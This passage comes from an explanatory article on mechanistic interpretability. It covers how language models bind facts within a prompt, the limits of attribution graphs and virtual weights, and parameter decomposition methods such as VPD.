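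Sometimes the relevant information is split between two places in the prompt. In other stories, a sentence says that one character can see what another is doing. Prakash and colleagues copied activations from a story where the first character could see the second into one where she couldn't, to make the model answer as if she knew what was in his container. Copying the activations at that sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, and copying those at the question and answer worked after layer 31. In the layers between, only copying both sets together worked. The researchers' explanation is that the address was by then in the sentence and the pointer in the question, so changing only one produced a mismatch.

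### Positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval

Most of these experiments used only two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* tested lists of up to 20 and found that order numbers become unreliable. Models supplement them with two other kinds of pointer. To tell the three apart, the researchers used pairs of prompts like these, which have people and cities in place of their people and foods:

- First prompt: Alice lives in Paris, Bob lives in London, Carol lives in Rome, Dan lives in Oslo. Where does Dan live?
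- Second prompt: Bob lives in Paris, Alice lives in Rome, Carol lives in London, Dan lives in Oslo. Where does Alice live?

They copied the activation at the last word of the second prompt into the first, just before the layer where the model retrieves its answer. Each kind of pointer then leads to a different city:

| Retrieval | Pointer in the copied activation | Result in the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
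| Positional | "The second pair" | London |
| Lexical | "The pair with Alice in it" | Paris |
| Reflexive | "The word Rome, wherever it is" | Rome |

If copying the activation had no effect, the answer would still be "Oslo".

Lexical retrieval is the most intuitive mechanism. Earlier layers copy "Alice" to the position of "Paris", and a query about Alice matches it there. But this doesn't work for the question "Who lives in Paris?", because the activation at "Alice" can't contain a city that comes later in the prompt. Reflexive retrieval handles this question by storing a pointer to "Alice" at "Paris". When the question mentions Paris, the model picks up this pointer and uses it to find "Alice".

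Because "Rome" is the correct answer to the second prompt, the copied activation could have contained the answer itself rather than a reflexive pointer. To test this, the researchers changed the second prompt so that its answer didn't appear anywhere in the first. The model did not give that answer when they copied the activation from the same layer as before, but it did when they copied it from one layer later, after retrieval. So the earlier activation contained a pointer, whose target was missing from the first prompt.

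Attention-blocking experiments support the same distinction. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy on reflexive retrieval fell to 6% when blocking in layers 8 to 12 kept the word in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence. Lexical retrieval remained 90% accurate even when the word in the question could not attend to any of the listed items in any layer, presumably because the word itself already specifies what to look for.

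Which pointer has most influence depends on the prompt. For the first and last pairs in a list of 20, positional retrieval was dominant. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others were items from neighbouring pairs, as if the model knew only roughly where to look. There the lexical pointer mattered most when the question asked for the last item in a group, and the reflexive pointer when it asked for the first. The researchers combined all three in a formula for the score of pair i:

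score(i) = w_pos N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex [i = i_L] + w_ref [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the pairs selected by the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, with a width σ that changes along the list. Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w are fitted to the model's behaviour. For Gemma 2 2B, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, where 1 means identical. Using the order number alone gave 0.44, slightly worse than treating every pair as equally likely.

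The pattern was similar in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers ran two of the tasks on all nine models and the full set of ten on two of them. The pattern also held under some changes in wording. When the researchers put long stretches of filler between the pairs, the lexical pointer weakened and the positional one became less precise. This may help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

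### Positional and symbolic circuits

Lexical retrieval requires a model to bring the members of a pair together in one activation, whereas positional retrieval only requires them to have the same order number. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) examined this difference in *Seeing to Generalize* because of a puzzle about models trained on images. Qwen3-VL-8B, which can process images, scored 76.0% on a text-only retrieval task, while the language model it was built from scored 62.6%.

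They reproduced the effect in a 12-layer transformer. Its prompts gave a list of coloured shapes ("red circle, green triangle"), then a list matching shapes to items ("circle: item A, triangle: item B"), and then a colour. For "red", the correct answer is item A. The model trained only on text used what Buzeta and colleagues call a positional circuit:

1. "Red" in the question finds "red" in the first list and picks up its order number.
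2. "Circle" in the second list finds "circle" in the first list and picks up the same number.
3. The answer position finds the item whose number matches the one from the question.

In this circuit, the pairing of red with circle is implicit in two activations having the same order number. No activation represents a red circle. Probes could easily read order numbers from the activations, but did poorly at reading the colour from the activation at a shape.

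After training on images, the model used symbolic circuits, the researchers' name for circuits that perform lexical retrieval. These first copy "red" to the position of "circle", where the colour then becomes much easier to read. In one version, the circuit also copies the colour to the position of the shape in the second list, and the answer position searches for that colour. In another, the circuit copies the shape to the position of the colour in the question, and the answer position searches for the shape. The version that developed depended on the network that processed the images, and sometimes on the random starting weights.

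Training never included more than eight shapes. On longer lists, the text-only model was 37.2% accurate and the image-trained model 69.5%. Buzeta and colleagues suggest that images discourage the use of order numbers because a red circle can appear anywhere in a picture. Images also produce longer inputs, which might explain part of the benefit. Spreading out the text with meaningless tokens raised the text-only model's accuracy only to 57.5%, and patching showed that it still relied mostly on positional retrieval.

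The evidence from full-sized models is weaker. Buzeta and colleagues measured the ratio of symbolic to positional retrieval strength in three generations of Qwen. The image-trained version had a higher ratio than the text-only version each time, but the difference was small in two generations (1.50 against 1.38, and 1.28 against 1.22). It was larger in Qwen 3 (2.46 against 1.82). All the ratios are above 1, so even the text-only versions relied more on symbolic retrieval by this measure. Ordinary text may already discourage a purely positional method, since it seldom presents facts in a neat list. The image-trained versions also had additional training, so images may not be the only reason for the difference.

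### Pairings that change

A prompt can also change a pairing after stating it, as when Alice and Bob exchange homes. A model could update its record immediately or only when asked about the pairing. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that models update only when asked. The prompts listed the contents of seven boxes, described objects being added, removed or moved, and then asked about one box.

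Probes trained on the last activation before CodeLlama-13B answered predicted whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy, where chance was about 50%. Probes for which box each object was in scored below 30%, where chance was about 12%. Probes for whether the prompt had mentioned an object did well. So apart from the answer, this activation is close to what the binding critique describes, because it records the objects but little about which boxes they are in. The other pairings must be elsewhere in the activations, because the model could have answered a question about another box.

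When an object is removed from a box, the model itself seems not to bind the removal to that box. Tang and colleagues found that it handles "remove the jar from Box 2" by giving the jar a tag that makes it a less likely answer whichever box the question is about. Such a tag could wrongly rule out a jar that is still in another box. The researchers used this finding to predict new kinds of error, found that models do make them, and partly corrected them by cancelling the tag. A list containing only "jar" and "removed" would therefore be accurate here, even though it leaves out the box.

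*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studies swaps. In its example, Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, an instruction swaps them, and the question is what Box R contains. Patching showed that information about the boxes passes through the swap sentence to the end of the prompt, while "sock" comes straight from its original position. The models apparently leave the original pairs in place and change the pointer when they process the question, so that a question about Box R leads to the pair for Box S. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to reach 89% accuracy on this task, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads.

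One group of these heads mainly determines where to read. To see how, Oh and Demberg estimated binding IDs in the heads' queries and keys by averaging, much as Feng and Steinhardt did. If the heads select a pair by matching labels, changing only the label in the query or only the labels in the keys should make them attend to the wrong pair, and changing both should restore the match. The table shows the change in the logarithm of the ratio of attention on the wrong pair to attention on the right one. A value of 2.66 means that the ratio became about 14 times as large.

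| Model | Query changed | Keys changed | Both changed | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

Gemma 2 9B behaves as the matching account predicts. Gemma 3 12B shows the same pattern, but the effects are so small that they only weakly support the account. In the two Llama models, only changing the keys has a clear effect, and changing the query as well doesn't cancel it.

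Oh and Demberg conclude that the Llama models carry binding information mainly in the keys. The keys can't be the full explanation, because the model computes them for the boxes before it reaches the question. If these heads select a different pair for each question, the difference has to come from the query. The Llama queries probably contain the label in a form that the averages missed, or the selection happens in other heads. Oh and Demberg warn that their method could miss labels that are nonlinear or spread over several parts of the space.

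### Bundled and spread-out pairings

Models therefore differ in whether they store a pairing in one activation. Direct binding and the symbolic circuits store it in one. Binding IDs and the positional circuit spread it over two positions, where matching labels connect its members. Lookbacks do some of both, because the activation at the word "coffee" refers to both Carla and her container, but only by their order numbers.

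Both arrangements can exist in the same network. In the vision transformer that Huang and colleagues probed, the patches held nearly all of the binding information and the summary activation held some of it. When a probe that multiplied parts of the summary together was restricted to scoring each combination by an inner product between a colour part and a shape part, it still recovered most of what it had before. The summary therefore seems to contain something like the products in Smolensky's codes.

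When a probe used attention to search the patches for an object in the image, its attention almost always peaked at that object's patch. The patches thus keep the objects separate, much as a prompt keeps facts separate, and attention can select one of them. This shows that a probe can read the information, but Huang and colleagues did not test whether the network uses it.

In every patching experiment on language models described here, researchers changed the model's answer by changing its activations or where its heads attended, while keeping the weights fixed. This is what we would expect if the strong version of the claim that circuits carry relations is false for in-context binding. But the experiments also support the modest version, because order numbers and binding IDs affect the answer only through heads whose queries and keys match them.

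How much a list leaves out also depends on the mechanism. After a symbolic circuit has copied "Alice" to the position of "Paris", the list at that one position nearly gives the pairing. If the model uses order numbers instead, a reader has to compare lists from different positions. Which positions and layers to compare can depend on the prompt's length, the question's direction and the model's training, so researchers have to find them by experiment.

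## What the arrows in a traced circuit say

Activation patching works best when researchers already suspect where a model stores a pairing. Circuit tracing needs only a prompt, from which it produces an attribution graph of the features that led to the model's answer. If the modest version of the reply is right, these graphs should contain the relations that a feature list leaves out.

### Building an attribution graph

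Ameisen and colleagues first replace a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE but imitates what the MLPs compute instead of reconstructing an activation. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the imitated MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, had 30 million features.

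The imitation is imperfect. In an 18-layer test model, the transcoder kept the most likely next token the same for about half of the test prompts. So for the prompt they want to explain, the researchers add back whatever the transcoder missed, as error terms. They also hold the attention patterns fixed at their original values, along with the factors that rescale activations between layers. The adjusted model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and the total input to any feature t is a plain sum:

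h_t = Σ a_s w_st

Here a_s is the activation of an earlier feature s, and w_st is the combined weight of the direct paths from s to t. Each term in the sum is one arrow in the graph. If a path goes through an attention head, w_st includes the share of attention that the head gave to the source position, so w_st also depends partly on the prompt.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

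The arrows track real influence. In one example, the 18-layer model completes the acronym for an invented "National Digital Analytics Group". The graph has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote "DAG", and suppressing the features for one word weakened the later features on its path. More generally, the graphs' estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature.

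### The arrow from "Paris"

Suppose again that, in the prompt about Alice and Bob ending in "Alice's city is", a head at the last word gives "Paris" a share of 0.88 and "London" a share of 0.12. Suppose also that each city's feature has an activation of 1, and that the head's output-value circuit connects it with a strength of 10 to a feature that promotes the city's name. The graph then has an arrow of 8.8 from "Paris" to "say Paris" and one of 1.2 from "London" to "say London".

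In the swapped version the two numbers switch, so the graph passes the swap test in a limited sense. But the difference comes entirely from the attention shares, which the method took as given. The model used the pairing of Alice with Paris to compute those shares, and no arrow shows this step.

The omission would lead to a wrong prediction. If the question were about Bob, the model would answer "London", but anyone relying on the graph would still expect "Paris", because the graph has no path by which the name in the question affects the choice of city. The perturbation experiments that Ameisen and colleagues use to check their graphs would not reveal the mistake, because they also hold the attention patterns fixed.

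Additive arrows also can't detect a matching pair in one step. Suppose that a person and a city have both reached the same position, and that the next feature should be active for Alice with Paris and for Bob with London, but not for the other two combinations. If h is the total input to this feature, then

h(Alice, Paris) + h(Bob, London) = h(Alice, London) + h(Bob, Paris)

because both sides add up the same contributions. If both inputs on the left are above the feature's threshold, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature will also respond to a wrong pair.

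Ameisen and colleagues derive this constraint to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition. For 36 + 59, the model has an intermediate feature for one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9, which promotes answers ending in 5. This composed feature is practical because there are only ten digits. Doing the same for people and cities would require a feature for every pair. Attention avoids the constraint because the query-key match multiplies features at one position by features at another, but freezing the attention patterns removes this multiplication from the graph.

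### Cases where the graph misses the point

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They chose case studies in which attention was not central to the computation, and they report that their graphs were "essentially useless" for many other prompts.

One prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", as an induction head would. The graph has an arrow from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. Another prompt asks in what year the Second World War ended and gives 1945 as option B. The graph connects the letter B in the list to the answer "B" but omits the step in which the model determined that 1945 was correct. The researchers needed a separate investigation to find three features that seemed to mark correct answers. They suggest that the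 model might also use a binding ID to group "B" with "1945".

The acronym graph may have a similar gap. "National" has hardly any influence in it, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to.

The method has since spread beyond Anthropic. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, free software that draws these graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters. They warn that the graphs often miss features relevant to attention.

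### Splitting the attention score

The repair by Kamath and colleagues starts from the query-key match. Use SAEs to write the activation at the position doing the reading as Σ aᵢvᵢ, and the activation at a position it might read from as Σ bⱼvⱼ. The head's score for that position is then

Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼ(vᵢᵀW_QᵀW_K vⱼ)

with some extra terms for biases and for whatever the SAEs missed. The coefficients aᵢ and bⱼ come from the activations and change with the prompt. The expression in brackets is a single number for each pair of features. It depends only on the weights and the feature directions, and it gives the strength with which feature i at one position draws the head towards feature j at another. (Many models also rotate queries and keys according to their positions, in which case the number depends on distance too.)

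In the Alice and Bob example, suppose earlier layers have marked each city with the person who lives there, and every active feature has a coefficient of 1. The interaction strengths below are invented to give the earlier scores of 3 and 1.

| Feature at the last word | Feature at the city | Strength | Added to score of "Paris" | Added to score of "London" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wants a city" | "city" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
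| "Alice" | "goes with Alice" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "Alice" | "goes with Bob" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 3 | 1 |

In the swapped version, "goes with Alice" is active at "London" instead, and the totals become 1 and 3, while the strengths stay the same. This example illustrates the modest version of the reply most clearly, because the activations record which city goes with Alice and the weights make that record affect the answer to a question about her.

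The table also shows why a large term doesn't necessarily explain where the head attends. The first row adds 1 to the scores of both cities, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax shares unchanged. Only the second row explains why the head attended more to Paris. Kamath and colleagues' method breaks down each position's score separately and has no automatic way to find the terms that make one position score higher than another, so a researcher has to compare the lists by hand.

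### What the repair explained

For the Aunt Sally prompt, Kamath and colleagues could now trace both steps. First, some heads at "Sally" attend to "Aunt" because a "first name" feature interacts with a feature for titles that precede names. These heads record at "Sally" that the previous word was "Aunt". Later, heads at the second "Aunt" attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of these later heads, the model stopped answering "Sally" and instead predicted common names for aunts.

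A longer version of the prompt, with "Aunt Mary Sue", shows that one score can combine several matches. The second "Mary" increases the head's attention to the word after the first "Mary", and features for aunts' names separately increase its attention to the same word. "Mary" interacts little with the aunt feature. Lists of the active features at each position would include all of these features but wouldn't show which ones interact.

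In the multiple-choice example, the heads attended to "correct answer" features. Weakening these features at option B and adding them at another option could change the model's choice. But Kamath and colleagues could not fully explain how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error terms obscured the earlier steps.

One case involving stored facts is a question about whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others when they clash. The interaction between "yellow" and "banana" is positive in the first group and negative in the second, and for "red" the signs are reversed. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

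Here the fact that bananas are yellow appears as a number computed from W_QᵀW_K and two feature directions. This supports the strong version of the reply for this stored fact, at least at this step. The example does less well on the statement test, because the same heads also helped check whether 18 + 5 = 23. They seem to detect that two things fit together, much as a binding ID does, without specifying that one is the colour of the other.

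Kamath and colleagues left the study of binding between entities in a prompt to future work. To explain binding, their method would need SAE features like "goes with Alice" or "first pair". If the dictionary lacks them, the part of the score that depends on the pairing ends up in the error terms.

### Looking for order and name

Lee and colleagues, who trained a single attention head on a two-part address, also studied binding in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, using a method that doesn't need a dictionary. They gave the models prompts that put nine objects in nine boxes and asked which box contained a particular object. For each head, they took the outer products of queries and keys and averaged them separately for keys that matched the query in some respect and keys that did not. Subtracting one average from the other leaves mainly the directions in which that kind of match affects the attention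 score.

The researchers looked for the positional matches (by order) and lexical matches (by the object's name) described in *Mixing Mechanisms*. In the nine heads that most often found the right box, positional matching usually took up two or three dimensions and lexical matching nine or ten. They then swapped these parts of the keys between the correct box and another one. Swapping either part moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random directions had almost no effect.

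For the running example, an analysis like this could divide the score of "Paris" into a part due to its being in the first pair, a part due to Alice's name, and a remainder. Lee and colleagues analyzed individual prompts this way and found that one head seemed to rely more on names than on order. They also saw that the head gave partial scores to wrong boxes, which the final attention shares would have hidden. Some of the score remained unexplained. Unlike circuit tracing, the method requires researchers to decide in advance which relation to look for.

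Without such a decision, the number of terms grows quickly. If a hundred features are active at each of two positions, a single head's score for that pair is a sum of 10,000 products. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces the work by training GPT-2 to attend to fewer positions. Over ten graphs, accounting for 90% of the attention heads' contribution took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the ordinary model. Each remaining match still needs an explanation. A team at Fudan University has instead added units to the graphs to stand in for attention heads. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers these graphs for a small Qwen model.

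### Reading weights without a prompt

An attribution graph covers only one prompt. A more ambitious way to find relations is to read them from the weights. To measure the direct connection between two features, researchers multiply the direction that the earlier one writes by the direction that the later one reads. The result, called a virtual weight, doesn't depend on the prompt.

This works quite well in narrow domains. When Ameisen and colleagues considered only features that were active in sums of two numbers below 100, most of the virtual weights made sense. For example, features for pairs of final digits connected to features for the final digit of the answer. But when they considered all features, many of the strongest connections seemed meaningless. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so two features can have a large virtual weight between them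 even if they are never active together. Such weights are called interference weights, and they arise from the same overlap that makes features interfere in the activations.

Turner and colleagues measured how common they are in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The researchers replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and multiplied out all the connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which gave about 331 million virtual weights. They measured two properties of these weights.

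A weight's effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's predictions. If a is the list of amounts that the weight adds to the scores of the possible next tokens, and p is the model's probabilities for those tokens, then

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

where E is the average over the training text and Var_p is the variance when each token counts in proportion to its probability. A weight that raises every score equally has no effect on the prediction, and its variance is zero. A weight that raises only a very unlikely token has a variance close to zero.

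Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's prediction error when the researchers remove the weight. It is negative if the model predicts better without the weight.

In one example, the model has read "ACETYLCHOLIN" and must predict the final "E". The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight can only make predictions worse, but it has little effect because other paths counteract it. It is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size moves the correct "E" up to second place.

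Across the whole model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. Turner and colleagues found that removing the least effective 70% increased prediction error very slightly, by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% increased it by less than 0.1 nats.

This still left too many weights for anyone to read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, which implies well over a hundred million helpful weights in a single-layer model. The researchers estimate that 2.43% of the weights provide 90% of the benefit, but even that would be about eight million connections.

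Weights do determine how features combine, but a table of weights doesn't show which combinations matter. To find that out, Turner and colleagues had to measure the weights' effects on about 537 million tokens of text, so they needed the activations too. This fits Olah's view that neither parameters nor activations make sense without the other.

The query-key weights, which in-context binding relies on, were generally less effective than the weights that act directly on the output, and had the same mixture of helpful and harmful connections. A large weight between "Alice" in a question and "goes with Alice" at a city would therefore be weak evidence that a model retrieves homes this way, unless researchers also saw it affect the answers.

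Turner and colleagues suspect that better units would help more than better ways of filtering the weights, and parameter decomposition is one attempt to find such units. Another approach is to train models in which most weights are zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports small circuits with understandable connections in such models, but the models are less capable for their size and hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

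### Features that weights can describe

Another way to test weights as a source of relations is to see how many features they can explain. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called WeightLens. It finds tokens and earlier features with unusually strong virtual weights to a given feature, and uses them to list tokens that might activate it. It then runs the model on these tokens and keeps the ones that do.

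WeightLens found a description for 58.8% of transcoder features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. These descriptions were about as good as those from methods that examine a feature's activations on large amounts of text. Some features in Gemma's later layers link a word to its usual continuation, such as "apologize" to "for", the sort of stable relation one would expect to find in weights.

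Most of the features without a description depend on context. A feature like "goes with Alice" would have to lack a description, because WeightLens keeps only tokens that activate a feature regardless of the surrounding text, and "Paris" should activate "goes with Alice" in only one of the two versions of the running example.

For such features, Golimblevskaia and colleagues offer a second method, CircuitLens, which runs the model on real text and traces which earlier tokens contributed to a feature, and through which attention heads. One feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on words with no obvious connection. CircuitLens traced its activity to earlier mentions of the same thing, or to words such as "the", "this" and "former". The feature seems to mark things already introduced or assumed to be known. A researcher looking only at the active words would have missed this relation between a word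 and its context.

But CircuitLens multiplies each token's contribution by the attention it received in that run. Like an attribution graph, it can show that an earlier mention contributed, but not why the head attended to it.

Different circuits can also activate the same feature. When Golimblevskaia and colleagues grouped each feature's examples by the attention heads and earlier features that contributed to its activation, features in one of Gemma's middle layers averaged 4.5 groups each. The same entry in a feature list can therefore result from different computations on different prompts.

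### Circuits made of neurons

Transcoders leave errors, and their features may not be the units that the model uses. Arora and colleagues avoid both problems by tracing circuits through a model's own MLP neurons. Neurons had looked unsuitable in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the MLP's output, which sums the contributions of many neurons. Measuring the neurons before this sum gave circuits about a hundred times smaller than using the output did. A better method for estimating each neuron's influence then made the circuits as small as those made of SAE features.

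In one of their tests, Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. When the researchers set all but about 200 neurons to their average values, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the right form. The connections were less sparse, and it took about 100,000 arrows between neurons to reproduce just over 80% of the preference.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 influential neurons they picked 23 with clear descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 questions of this kind, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could usually make the model name the state instead of its capital. So some of the steps that combine stored facts appear in the model's own units and are not just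 a product of training a transcoder.

Arrows between neurons also leave out why an attention head attends to one word rather than another, because Arora and colleagues, too, freeze the attention patterns when they calculate influence. In their verb test, "The athlete that the managers like" should be followed by "does", since the subject is "athlete" and not "managers". Detecting one singular and one plural noun isn't enough to choose the verb; the model has to identify which noun is the subject. A neuron circuit could show information about "athlete" reaching the verb, but its arrows would omit the query-key match that made a head attend to "athlete" rather than "managers".

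## Using the weights to decide what the features are

Most of the circuits so far start from units that researchers chose beforehand, such as SAE features, transcoder features or neurons. The modest version of the reply also seems to assume that researchers settle this vocabulary of units first and find the relations afterwards. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) cites a worry from Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) that methods based on activations may miss structure that the weights carry. If they do, researchers can't settle the vocabulary until they know how the model uses it.

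### Red squares and blue circles

Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine a model that represents coloured shapes, and whose later layers use colour and shape separately. The model's own features are therefore factored. But an SAE trained on its activations might learn composed features instead, such as "red square" and "blue circle". With 10 colours, 10 shapes and one object at a time, the two dictionaries compare as follows:

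| Dictionary | Entries | Active for a red square | Sum of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composed | 100 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Factored | 20 | 2 | 2 |

The last column assumes that the activation for a red square is v(red) + v(square), and that these vectors are perpendicular and have length one. Their sum has length √2, or about 1.41, so a composed feature of length one needs a coefficient of 1.41, while the factored features need a coefficient of 1 each.

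Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the choice between them depends on the sparsity penalty. The composed dictionary has the lower penalty whether the penalty counts the active features or adds up their coefficients, and making the penalty stronger or weaker doesn't change that. Limiting the dictionary to 20 entries would rule out the composed version, but one would have to know in advance that 20 was the right number.

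SAEs sometimes favour factored features over composed ones. If k colours and k shapes are active at once, and every colour goes with every shape, the composed dictionary has k² active entries and the factored one has 2k. With three of each, that is 9 against 6, so the sparsity penalty favours the factored version. Chughtai and Bushnaq argue that the model need not use the sparser version.

Activations alone can't settle what the features are, because two models can have identical activations at one layer and use them differently. Suppose a later neuron in the first model computes max(0, red), so it responds to anything red, while a later neuron in the second computes max(0, red + square − 1), so it responds only to red squares. An SAE trained on that layer would get the same data from both models, so it couldn't distinguish them. This is the reverse of the swapped prompts about Alice and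 Bob, because here only the weights differ.

The choice of dictionary also affects whether there seems to be a binding problem. In a plain sum of color and shape features, a red square with a blue circle has the same representation as a blue square with a red circle.

A composed dictionary can reconstruct that sum from either pair of features, so its list of features could include a pairing, such as "red square", that the activation doesn't contain.

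In another of Chughtai and Bushnaq's examples, which doesn't involve combinations, an MLP with ten neurons approximates x² by a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, and the rest of the network uses only that sum. Only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space matters, but the activations don't show which one. An SAE would probably find other directions, some of which might look meaningful.

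### When no single dictionary fits

Bushnaq has also described a model that represents a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional space, where the dimensions correspond to attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits use the animals, for instance to look up facts about elephants, while others use the attributes, for instance to infer that a furry animal may cause allergies. Neither a vocabulary of animals nor one of attributes would therefore be enough on its own. The model might even use the same "size" direction for houses and economies.

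If fᵢ are the animal directions and gⱼ the attribute directions, one can write the activation in two ways:

x = Σ aᵢfᵢ or x = Σ bⱼgⱼ

With the animal dictionary, a circuit that uses size connects to a thousand animals, and with the attribute dictionary, a circuit that stores a fact about elephants connects to fifty attributes. Combining the dictionaries doesn't help, because each one's sum is already x, so together they give 2x. Halving every coefficient would bring the total back to x, but the elephant circuit would seem to get half its input from "elephant" and half from the attributes.

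One objection was that this model has no real concept of an elephant, since it can't separate an elephant from its usual attributes. Bushnaq replied that the difficulty would probably remain even if one added fifty more dimensions in which each animal had its own random code.

This is a thought experiment, and Bushnaq only guesses that real models are often like this, because there is little reason for different circuits to use the same set of features. But it does show that two common assumptions are separate, since every feature could be a direction that a probe can read without the activation being a sum of all the features multiplied by their strengths.

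### Whether the wrong vocabulary matters

In the discussion that followed Chughtai and Bushnaq's argument, one critic replied that composed features don't misrepresent anything. Take a later neuron with input weights w that depends on colour but not shape, so that w·v(square) = 0. Then

w·(v(red) + v(square)) = w·v(red)

so the arrow from "red square" is exactly as strong as the arrow from "red" would have been. The same is true of "red circle" and the other red shapes. Ten arrows together cover the cases that one arrow from "red" would cover, which makes the graph longer but not false. The critic also thought that knowing which concepts a model represents would be a great advance, even without knowing how the model divides them up.

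The reply was that the same defense would work for raw neurons. They describe the activations perfectly, and anyone who knew enough about the later computation could work out the features from them. But a decomposition is supposed to find the right units. If researchers need the later computation to find those units, the activations alone are not enough.

The critic seems right about combinations that the dictionary covers. A composed dictionary may be adequate for noticing that a prompt is about something red. The reply is stronger for new combinations. If red hexagons never occurred in the SAE's training data, none of the ten arrows would predict how the neuron responds to one, but an arrow from "red" would. Chughtai and Bushnaq accept that their argument is not decisive and that decomposing activations could still be a useful first step.

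The modest version can absorb all this by giving up its order of work, which Olah's view of parameters and activations never required.

### Splitting weights into pieces

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights. The interpretability company Goodfire argues that reading a model's activations, which it calls the model's "thoughts", doesn't immediately explain the computations that produced them. Its latest method is adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and a remainder:

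W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece is an outer product, like the entries in the associative memory for countries and capitals. It takes the inner product of the activation with V_c and outputs U_c multiplied by the result, so V_c is the direction it reads and U_c is the direction it writes. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, so the method can allow for superposition.

A matrix can be split like this in infinitely many ways. VPD looks for a split where the model uses few pieces on any given input and removing the others makes no difference. A second network estimates how much each piece matters at each token position, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate is g, the method can set the piece's strength anywhere from g to 1, so a piece stays fully on when g = 1 and can take any strength from off to fully on when g = 0.

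VPD's adversarial step then searches for the settings within these limits that change the model's output the most, and trains the pieces to make that change small. It would be much easier to require only that the output stays the same when all the unneeded pieces are off together.

The coloured shapes show why the stricter test matters. Suppose that a layer should write a vector t whenever something is red. A factored piece, t v(red)ᵀ, does this for any shape. A composed decomposition could use ten pieces instead, one for each shape, of the form

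½ t (v(red) + v(shape))ᵀ

For a red square, the "red square" piece writes t, as it should, so the method might mark the other nine as unneeded. But each of those nine reads "red" and writes ½t if it is on, so with all nine on, the total is 5.5t instead of t. The adversarial test would find this error and reject the decomposition, whereas a test that switched off all nine would accept it.

### Results on a small language model

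Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that the method could use up to 38,912 pieces but used only about 10,000. On average, the model needed 205 of them at each token position.

The pieces reproduce the model imperfectly. With all of them on and the remainder left out, the model predicted text as well as it had after 82% of its training. With only the pieces marked as needed, it did as well as it had after 8% to 12%, depending on the cutoff. The SAE for GPT-4 did about as well, but it replaced activations at a single layer, whereas VPD replaced 24 matrices at once. The comparison is rough because the models differ so much in size.

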